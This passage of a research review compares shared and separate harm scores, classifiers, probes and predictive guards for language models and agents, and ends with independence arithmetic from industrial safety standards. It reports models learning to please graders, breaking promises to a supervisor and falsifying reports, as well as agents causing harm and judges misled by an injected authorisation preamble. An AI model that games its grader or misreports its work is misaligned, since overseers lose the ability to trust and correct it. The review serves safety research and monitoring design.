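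The Safe RLHF paper tested the value of separate labels by having annotators give a single overall preference between the first round's responses. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65 percent of the time, compared with 69.00 percent for separate helpfulness labels and 66.53 percent for separate safety labels. Training on the overall preference made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

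Another set of runs kept both scores but fixed the multiplier in advance, at seven values between 0.01 and 100. None matched the version with an adjustable multiplier, and extreme values reduced either helpfulness or harmlessness. Since the fixed-multiplier runs also had separate reward and cost models, the adjustable version's advantage over them came from adjusting the multiplier, not from separation.

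The experiments therefore support separate labels and an adjustable penalty, but they are not evidence for separate weights, because none of the comparisons included a single network with two outputs, which could have learned from the same two sets of labels.

Later methods mostly change how training uses the two scores. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, HC-RLHF (2025) addresses the weakness of a limit on average cost by replacing it with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD (2026) does so by constraining the distribution of costs. SafeDPO (2025) reaches the constrained solution through supervised learning. LARA, the method proposed in the Lagrangian paper, leaves the chat model unchanged and trades reward against cost as it generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. These methods start from a separate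 cost signal, so they add little evidence on whether it works better than a combined one.

### Stand-alone classifiers and probes

Developers also use harm scores after training, to check requests to a deployed model. A stand-alone classifier processes the request with its own network. A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the main model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the request. In the terms used for robots, the stand-alone classifier is a separate encoder and the probe is a frozen-latent head.

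Anthropic's first-generation system of stand-alone classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent, according to the company's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested designs that need less computation. They trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The test prompts included attempts disguised in ways absent from the training data and real attempts by human testers.

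| Classifier | Added compute | Detection at low false-refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, a quarter of the main model's cost | 25% | reference |
| One retrained layer on the main model | about 4% | similar to the reference |
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | about 0.1% | between stand-alone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe that averages over the whole prompt | about 0.1% | below a stand-alone classifier costing 0.6% |

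The computation figures for the retrained layer and the probes are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Even so, one layer or one small probe clearly requires far less computation than a second model.

Sharing layers with the main model especially improved performance on unfamiliar prompts. On prompts like those in training, the classifiers with retrained layers had a higher loss than fully trained models that matched them on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger main model helped the classifiers generalise. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one made no clear difference. Most of the useful knowledge was apparently already in the main model, so the harm labels only had to teach the classifier to use it.

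They branched the classifier off the main model at a late layer, which avoids the problems of training the main model itself as a classifier. That alternative, a joint head, could have side effects on the model's ordinary work, complicate its training and make the classifier harder to update.

The stand-alone models might have done better with more training data. Cunningham and colleagues also caution that nobody had attacked these classifiers directly, and that probes might be less robust because they are part of the model under attack.

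### Probes at Google DeepMind

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compares them with Gemini models prompted to classify each request. One of the prompted models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also the model the probes monitored, so this classifier had the same weights as the model it was checking but ran separately.

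| Classifier | Missed harm, short prompts | Missed harm, very long prompts | Missed harm, conversations | False refusals, ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| Redesigned probe, trained without long prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |

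The ordinary attention probe did well on short prompts but failed on very long ones. Training it on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times the resources. The redesigned probe, which uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, did nearly as well without those extra resources. The activations therefore already contained the information, but the original probe failed to use it. Li and Shen would call this an accessibility or fitting gap.

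The redesigned probe still struggled with conversations, missing about twice as many attacks as the prompted model did, even though it had trained on them. Reading activations takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the prompted model, but that second run lets the model work directly on the question of harm.

Overall scores can hide such failures. Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a weighted error in which a false refusal of ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when nearly all requests are harmless, but a simple linear probe had a weighted error of only 6.2 percent even though it missed 99 percent of the attacks in very long prompts.

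Both companies found that the two kinds of classifier worked well together, with a probe checking every request and a larger model checking only those the probe is unsure about. If the probe adds 0.1 percent to the computing cost, the larger classifier costs as much to run as the main model, and 5 percent of requests reach it, the total added cost is 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 percent. At Google DeepMind, this combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Cunningham and colleagues sometimes saw a similar improvement and attribute it to the two classifiers making different mistakes.

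Anthropic's current design also combines probes with external classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this system refuses 0.05 percent of production traffic and adds about 1 percent to computation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

Probes depend on what the main model represents, and a model could in principle learn when to refuse without representing harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models represent both harmfulness and refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input, which includes formatting after the request. At the first position, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless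 of whether the model then refused. At the second, they clustered by whether the model refused.

Subtracting one group's average activation from another's gives a direction in activation space. Zhao and colleagues report that for Llama 2, the cosine of the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to its activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

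A commenter on a post about the research, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems mainly to trigger words associated with refusing. The direction may therefore not represent a considered decision to decline, but this doesn't undermine the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction.

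A classifier based on the harmfulness groups matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a stand-alone safety model, on several kinds of difficult prompt. It also kept working after Zhao and colleagues retrained the main model to comply with harmful requests, because the retraining barely changed how the model represented harm. A harm score can therefore remain useful when the underlying model's behaviour changes, at least when the change is fairly shallow. However, harmfulness directions varied between risk categories, so a probe trained on one category may miss harm in another.

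Harm information is also spread across a model's layers. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, presents SIREN, a classifier that combines features from many internal layers because guard models that use only the last layer miss some of those features.

### Keeping harm in the training data

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data, which resembles removing hazards from a robot's world model and can have a similar drawback. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share varied from 0 to 25 percent.

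Probes on the model with 25 percent forum text were about one percentage point more accurate on average at recognising toxicity. More importantly, some parts of the network became especially good at recognising it. Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts the activations of selected parts of the network away from toxicity while the model generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the resulting text on a scale from 0 to 100.

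| Treatment | Clean pretraining data | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on the forum text made the model more toxic before steering but easier to correct. Weak steering had almost no effect on how well either model predicted ordinary text. Strong steering made predictions worse, particularly in the model trained on forum text. With more than 10 percent forum text, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

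A toy experiment suggests why the extra data helped. When a network has more features than dimensions, some features' directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measured a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. A probe can then read the feature with less interference from other features, and steering it disturbs them less.

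The results come from small models and one automatic measure of toxicity, so the 10 percent figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, they suggest that developers should separate harm labels and harm scores from the world model but keep examples of harm in its training data.

### When training exploits the score

Training against a harm score can exploit the score's errors, just as a planner's search can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, training other reward models to imitate it, and optimising language models against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising.

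One way to optimise is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest imitation score. The gold score then follows the curve

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected responses and the original model's. The constants α and β describe the initial gain and the later loss. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4, the gain is gone. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger reward models reached higher peaks, which supports starting a harm score from a capable pretrained model.

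Llama 2's developers limited the problem by penalising divergence from the original chat model and by collecting new comparisons on its latest responses. Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model in each round, but their adjustable penalty adds another risk. If the chat model produces harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless, the average cost falls and λ falls with it, so training puts less weight on harm just when the harm score has become unreliable.

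*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the true reward also rises and then falls when developers train a chat model directly on human preferences, without a reward model. It criticises earlier research for rarely asking how far a model trained on a given set of preference data can move before the true reward declines. That distance is likely to be short for rare harms, which have few labels.

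### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may also learn to aim for whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Developers can't tell such a model from one that pursues their goal as long as the two goals require the same behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two goals by changing what models had learned about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish a coding task.

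The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that contained no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the higher rate before reading any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards honesty produced most of the difference. A second test, in which the models could falsify reports, showed a similar change between the early and late versions. The grader's influence also grew across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

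The evidence that models become more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader on one coding choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

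### Whether sharing makes exploitation worse

None of these experiments compared chat models trained against shared and separate harm scores under otherwise equal conditions, so the evidence is indirect. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that separate weights offer little protection. A model can learn what a grader rewards from the grader's scores, even when the grader is entirely outside the model.

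Initialising the scorer and the chat model from the same weights probably helps, because a scorer that has as much knowledge as the chat model leaves fewer mistakes to exploit. Sharing activations during training is riskier. If developers train a chat model to lower a probe's harm reading on its activations, the responses could become less harmful, or the activations could change so that the probe no longer detects harm. A frozen copy of the model that reads only the finished text rules out the second possibility. A probe can therefore be a poor training target even if it monitors a deployed model well.

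Developers can also reserve one harm score, using it neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it. If the training score improves and the reserved score doesn't, the model is probably exploiting flaws in the training score. But two scores built from the same pretrained model and trained on similar labels may miss the same harms, so people still need to label some of the model's newest responses.

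## Guards that predict what an agent's action will do

The harm scores used for chat models rate text. A language model can also work as an agent that calls software tools to edit files, send emails or book appointments. A command that looks harmless can then do damage several steps later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of the Python programming language to get a project to run, which breaks other programs that need the old version. A guard can block such a command in time only if it predicts what the command will do, so it needs a world model.

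### From a proposed action to a verdict

The world model in SafePred is itself a language model that makes its predictions in words. Each time the agent proposes an action, the guard follows these steps:

1. It collects the task, the current screen, the agent's plan, its last seven steps and a list of safety policies.
2. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that nobody can undo.
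3. It lists the policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the guard explains the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts its guard on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The guard predicts the state after each tool call and removes tools that could cause harm from that state, so an agent that might have switched off a firewall has to configure individual ports instead. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects phone agents. It first screens the user's instruction and then describes in words what each tap would lead to, which takes far less computation than generating an image of the next screen. It raised one agent's score from 0.191 to 0.596 on a scale that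 rewards both refusing risky tasks and completing harmless ones.

All three guards judge an action in a separate run from the agent's, often with a different model. But within each guard, a single network both predicts what the action will do and judges its harm. The harm estimate can therefore draw on a world model, though not necessarily the agent's.

Chen and colleagues tested their guard, SafePred, on 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark. The agent complied with the safety policies in 87 tasks without a guard and in 99 with SafePred. It complied in 93 with a reactive guard, which used the same underlying model but judged only the present state and action. On a second benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, compliance was 54.8 percent without a guard, 92.9 percent with the reactive guard and 97.6 percent with SafePred.

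There is little evidence that prediction helps when harm is delayed, which is where it should matter most. The percentages reported for delayed risks correspond to 44 tasks. The agent complied in all 44 with SafePred, and in 41 with either the reactive guard or no guard. SafePred also depends on a strong world model. With smaller models, overall compliance on OS-Harm reached only 92 to 94 percent, and the agent completed barely more tasks than it did unguarded.

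### Whether blocking makes agents safer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, varied how much influence predictions had over an agent. In the first setting, the agent had no predictor. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and could ignore the result. In the third and strictest setting, a guard checked proposed actions and blocked those it judged too risky. For example, an agent about to publish a report containing private identifiers might publish it in the first setting, might ask for a prediction and receive a warning in the second, and would have to remove the identifiers in the third.

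The tests covered four models on digital office workflows and simulated household chores, with each model also serving as its own predictor. Safety adherence runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent oversteps limits on tools, resources or information. Confirmed safe success is the percentage of runs that complete the chore and pass every safety check. Each cell gives the results with no prediction, with optional advice and with blocking.

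| Model | Safety adherence, workflows | Task completion, workflows | Confirmed safe success, chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

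Blocking raised safety adherence for all four models on the workflows, but raised confirmed safe success for only one on the chores. If we leave out runs with inconclusive safety checks, GPT-5.6-Terra also improved, by 2.2 points.

Some of these differences are probably noise. Safety adherence was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in Qwen3.5-27B's three workflow baselines without prediction. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than that 2-point spread. On the chores, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested advice, yet its confirmed safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Only Gemini's rise and GLM's fall under blocking are larger than that.

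Optional advice had little effect, partly because the agents seldom asked for it. They asked in 25 to 47 percent of workflow runs and at most 16 percent of chores. On the workflows, they changed their next action about 90 percent of the time after asking, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20 percent.

Blocking also raised average token use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 on the workflows, a factor of 6.31, and by a factor of 3.15 on the chores.

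Blocking raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence by 8.3 points when the model served as its own predictor, but by only 2.7 points when Gemini made the predictions and 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. This is weak evidence against separating the guard's weights from the agent's, since the predictors may also have differed in skill or strictness.

### What the predictions contribute

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, where the later actions and their safety labels were already known. As in the wax task, accuracy was often high even when detection of risk was poor, because a predictor can score well by being right about safe actions. Several predictors missed more risks when asked about later actions than about the current one, and were also less likely to name a policy that the action violated. The decline was uneven, and one model built to simulate agents'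 environments kept a fairly stable detection rate. Predicting the risk of a later action was difficult partly because the predictor had to guess what the agent would choose to do as well as what its current action would cause.

They then corrupted the guard's feedback in five ways to test whether the agents relied on its content. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety adherence from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM showed a similar pattern, but most of the corruptions lowered both scores for Gemini.

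This result is less surprising than it sounds, because four of the five corruptions damaged only the explanation. They left intact the original judgement of whether the action was risky, which the guard used to decide what to block, so the agents still benefited from a real prediction. The test does show that the explanation helped the agents find a way to finish the task more than it helped them stay safe.

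Only the fifth corruption reversed the judgement, so that the guard blocked actions it rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. The agents broke few rules because they could hardly do anything. Qwen's safety adherence rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety adherence and 4.7 for completion.

In another test, the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and judged the actual result, which removes most of the uncertainty about the action's immediate effect. Qwen's safety adherence was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Gemini's adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its task completion improved slightly. A correct verdict on one action helps only if the agent takes it into account in later choices and the safety checks cover the relevant harm.

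A guard's correct warning can fail to stop an unsafe action. In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard put the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, although nothing had changed. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

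These results weaken a common argument for predictive guards, that agents with such a guard cause less harm than agents without one. Besides its predictions, the guard adds blocking, second attempts and several times as much computation, any of which could explain the improvement. A fairer comparison would use a guard that blocks just as often without predicting anything, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one. Their guards also relied on prompting, so a guard trained to make useful predictions might do better.

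### Training prediction and judgement together

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard of this kind and compared joint with separate training. Their guard is a small language model that performs two tasks. Given a partial record of an agent's work, it summarizes what will probably happen next, then uses both the record and the summary to label the work safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only an unsafe label blocks the agent.

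During training, the model writes eight summaries for each example and makes eight judgements from each summary. The reward for a summary is

(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness.

Similarity measures how well the summary matches what happened next. Usefulness is the average reward of the judgements based on the summary, where a correct label counts for 0.9 and a correct format for 0.1. With λ = 0.5, suppose a summary has a similarity of 0.6 and leads to six correct labels out of eight, with all eight in the right format. Its usefulness is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.775, and its reward is 0.69. A less faithful summary with a similarity of 0.4 would have a reward of 0.70 if all eight labels were correct and in the right format. The model therefore learns to predict the details that matter for judging harm, even if the summary becomes less faithful.

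The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks the agent completed on one benchmark and, for three benchmarks, the percentage of attacks or hazards that led it to cause harm. LPS-Bench focuses on plans whose harm comes later.

| Guard | Harmless tasks completed | Harm, AgentDojo | Harm, AgentLAB | Harm, LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 16.6 | 28.8 | 84.2 |
| Joint training | 68.0 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
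| Separate training of the two tasks | 63.9 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 48.4 |
| No training in prediction | 52.6 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Summaries rewarded only for similarity | 35.1 | 8.9 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| Joint training, given the true future | 68.0 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |

Training the guard separately rather than jointly raised the average rate of harm from 7.2 to 25.4 percent, mostly because of LPS-Bench. The separately trained guard even let through more harm than a guard that had never been trained to predict, but it may simply have been more permissive, since it also let the agent complete more harmless tasks. Permissiveness can't explain the advantage of joint training over separate training, because the jointly trained guard let through less harm while letting the agent complete more harmless tasks.

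This is the most direct evidence that separating a harm judgement from the prediction it uses can worsen results. But Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once. They also don't say whether the separately trained tasks still shared weights, so the experiment tests separate training signals but may not test separate networks. The difference in harmless tasks is also small, at 66 against 62 out of 97.

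The result isn't evidence for merging the guard with the agent either. The guard was an 8-billion-parameter model monitoring a different model with 32 billion parameters, so its harm judgements shared a world model with its own predictions but not with the agent. SafeMCP and SeerGuard also train one model to both predict and judge, and keep it separate from the agent. None of these guards has a bound on missed harm like the one Bengio and colleagues proved for their guardrail.

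### Knowing, connecting and acting

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent still needs a guard when it knows enough to recognise the harm. It uses 600 office scenarios in which no single page looks dangerous. In one, the agent has to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, the session is in a hot tub at 40°C. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

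Each scenario also had a harmless version, here with the tub at 32°C, and a version in which the user stated the two facts in one sentence. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed some of the models the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed or stop. The table gives the ranges for general-purpose open-weight and flagship models, with and without a reasoning step before each action.

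| Result | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm, facts on separate pages | 71–92% | 18–52% |
| Caused the harm, facts stated by the user | 7–22% | 1–6% |
| Completed the harmless version | 93–100% | 92–98% |
| Answered "stop" to the harmful version | 62–73% | 90–97% |
| Answered "stop" to the harmless version | 38–44% | 9–15% |

The agents had the information they needed. They opened the page containing the decisive fact about the person in at least 99.3 percent of runs, and when asked, they reported that fact correctly in 84 to 95 percent of cases. They usually refused when the user presented the facts together, so they could recognise the hazard.

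Without reasoning, the models mainly failed to connect the facts. They answered "stop" to many harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and almost never mentioned the person's condition in what they wrote before a harmful booking. With reasoning, they usually connected the facts but often failed to act on the connection. For between 81 and 89 percent of the harms they caused, they had answered "stop" when asked separately. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then booked it.

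A harm judgement can therefore share the planner's world model and still fail to control what the agent does. A separate run of the same model, with the power to block the agent, could help even without extra knowledge. If the "stop" answers had blocked the agents that used reasoning, the rate of harm would have fallen from 18–51 percent to between 2 and 10 percent, but 9 to 15 percent of harmless tasks would have been refused.

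That estimate depends on the guard seeing all the decisive pages. When Zhou and colleagues interrupted one model just before the final click and asked whether to go ahead, harmful bookings fell by only 5 points without reasoning and 12 points with it. The model answered "stop" in 29 to 45 percent of harmful cases when the relevant fact was in the person's record on the current screen, but in only 2 to 14 percent when the fact was in an email it had read earlier. A guard like SafePred, which receives only the last seven steps, could have the same problem, because these tasks begin with the email and take at least 10 to 12 steps.

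Where a warning appears also affects how often the agent causes harm. The same model without reasoning caused harm in 58 percent of runs when the sentence stating the hazard was in the email, but in 14 percent when the user quoted that sentence in the instruction. A guard that only advises should therefore probably put its warning in the agent's instructions.

The proprietary models in the study caused harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs but finished only 24 to 84 percent of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm and finished 78 percent. Some of the others finished few tasks, so their low rates of harm partly reflect inaction.

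### One judge with all the evidence, or two

Once an agent has finished, a judge can look for damage directly instead of predicting it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested the effect of separate inputs in this situation. One judge read the record of what the agent did and said, another could inspect the changed environment but not the record, and a third had access to both. All three used the same language model and the same definition of harm. The table also includes the union of the first two judges, which reports harm if either does.

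| Evidence | Harms found, file system (of 44) | Harms found, browser (of 22) | Harms found, OS-Harm (of 61) | False alarms, OS-Harm (of 86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 30 | 5 | 41 | 6 |
| Environment only | 39 | 21 | 39 | 14 |
| One judge with both | 40 | 20 | 42 | 14 |
| Union of two separate verdicts | 41 | 21 | 47 | 15 |

On the first two test sets combined, the union found 94 percent of the harms, compared with 53 percent for the record alone. On OS-Harm, the figures were 77 and 67 percent. The two kinds of evidence revealed different harms. The record might show that an agent saved a payment card in the browser but not that this replaced the user's own card. A judge that inspected only the environment could miss an agent that obeyed a malicious instruction without changing anything, and could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

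The single judge with both kinds of evidence did slightly worse than the union on every set, though by only one or two cases on the first two. On OS-Harm the union found five more harms with one more false alarm, so its advantage there didn't come from simply reporting harm more readily.

A likely reason is that the judge searched less when it had the record. On OS-Harm, it averaged 12.6 tool calls per case with the record, compared with 24.1 for the judge with only the environment. More evidence still helped in some cases. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the version with both inputs found 23 of 30 harms, compared with 18 for the environment alone, though the union contained 25.

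The record can also mislead a judge, because the agent writes part of it and the user's request frames it. Setia and colleagues kept the agent's harmful command and its result the same but added a preamble to the task saying that the work was authorised. The judge that read only the record then caught one of six harms, down from four, while the judge that inspected only the environment caught all six with or without the preamble. Six cases are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the preamble could not affect the second judge, which never received it.

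This result is compatible with the one from JANUS, where the judgement used the prediction as input and so had to learn how far to rely on it. Here, each judge could reach a verdict without the other's evidence, and keeping the judges separate stopped one source of evidence from replacing the other.

The environment judge alone cost about 1.7 times as much per case as the combined one. Setia and colleagues suggest running it once over a set of test tasks, rather than as a live monitor, to find harms that the fixed checks miss. Engineers could then write cheap new checks for those harms.

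## Independent safety monitors in industry, aircraft and cars

Engineers began separating safety functions from control long before language-model agents had guards. In a chemical plant, one system continuously adjusts valves to hold a reactor at its target pressure, and another shuts off the feed only if the pressure passes a limit. The second system is often needed because the first has failed. If one computer did both jobs, the fault that let the pressure rise could also prevent the shutdown.

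The protective function is also simpler to test because it only compares a reading with a limit, but it has little other information about the plant.

### What the standards require

IEC 61511, the international standard for process plants, covers the protection chain from sensor through logic to shut-off valve. It grades the chain by how often it may fail when needed. At the second of its four levels, for example, that is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 times. Unless engineers build the control system to the same standard, they must keep it separate enough from the protection chain that its faults can't compromise the protection.

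Car makers run many functions on shared computers, so their standard, ISO 26262, defines two conditions, freedom from interference and independence. Freedom from interference means a fault in one component doesn't spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. Memory protection, for instance, can stop the entertainment software from overwriting the braking software's data. Independence also rules out a common cause that disables both components. Engineers may split a strict safety requirement between two components and build each to a lower grade only if the components are independent. A harm predictor in its own protected process could be free from interference, but it would not be independent of the planner if both used the same latent.

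For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, in which a verified monitor keeps an unverified function within safe bounds. Hobbs and colleagues describe one school of thought that focuses most verification on the monitor, the backup controller and the switching logic, to certify advanced controllers that can't meet current standards on their own.

### The Simplex architecture

Many of these monitors follow a design called Simplex. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers build and run it in five steps:

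1. They define the admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit. For the delivery robot, these might be the states in which it isn't touching anything.
2. They design a simple controller whose only job is safety, such as one that brakes as hard as possible.
3. They work out the recoverable set, which contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on.
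4. While the machine runs, the decision module checks whether the complex controller's next action could take it out of the recoverable set. If so, the simple controller takes over.
5. The decision module can return control once the machine is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

Suppose the robot approaches a closed door at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1²/2 = 0.5 metres to stop, so it can recover if the door is at least that far away. But the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller might accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared between checks. The robot would then cover 0.10 metres and need another 0.55 to stop. The module therefore has to switch at about 0.65 metres.

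This calculation uses a dynamics model simple enough to check by hand. It works because the door stays shut. If someone steps out 0.3 metres ahead, the robot is outside the recoverable set and braking can't prevent a collision. If engineers assumed that any door might open at any moment, the robot would have to pass every door at no more than √(2 × 0.3) = 0.77 metres per second, even in an empty building. A simple monitor that assumes the worst doesn't need the planner's predictions, but it restricts many safe actions.

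*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic can be no better than the description of the recoverable set. Some designs calculate a switching formula in advance and look one control period ahead. Others compute the reachable states while the machine runs. Another checks whole sequences of commands and uses a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

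The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes the safety controller or the decision module removes the safety guarantee. The decision module also needs to know the machine's state. If it gets its position estimate from the complex controller's software, an error there can affect both the module and the controller.

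### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose two channels each miss 1 hazard in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 cases. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The joint rate is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so eliminating every other kind of failure would barely help. Cutting the common share from 5 to 1 percent would lower the joint rate to about 1 in 90,000.

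The benefit also depends on how engineers combine the channels. The table assumes that each channel misses 1,000 of every million hazards and raises a false alarm in 1,000 of every million safe situations. Any common cause affects all the channels.

| The machine stops if | Missed, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed, 5% common cause | False alarms, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
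| the only channel objects | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| either of two objects | 1 | 1,999 | 51 | 1,949 |
| both of two object | 1,999 | 1 | 1,949 | 51 |
| two of three object | 3 | 3 | 53 | 53 |

Detectors can fail together even without a shared component, because some situations are hard for any detector. Suppose 1 percent of doorways are dark, and two separately built detectors each miss a tenth of the people in dark doorways and nobody elsewhere. Each misses 1 person in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors within dark doorways are independent, both miss the same person 0.01 × 0.1² of the time, or 1 in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software in 1985. In their model, the joint failure rate is the square of the average rate plus the variance in difficulty between situations.

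Testing can reveal dependence between two channels but can rarely rule it out at the required level. To show with 95 percent confidence that the channels jointly miss fewer than 1 hazard in a million, engineers would need to test about 3 million hazards without a joint miss. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours, which by the same calculation would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

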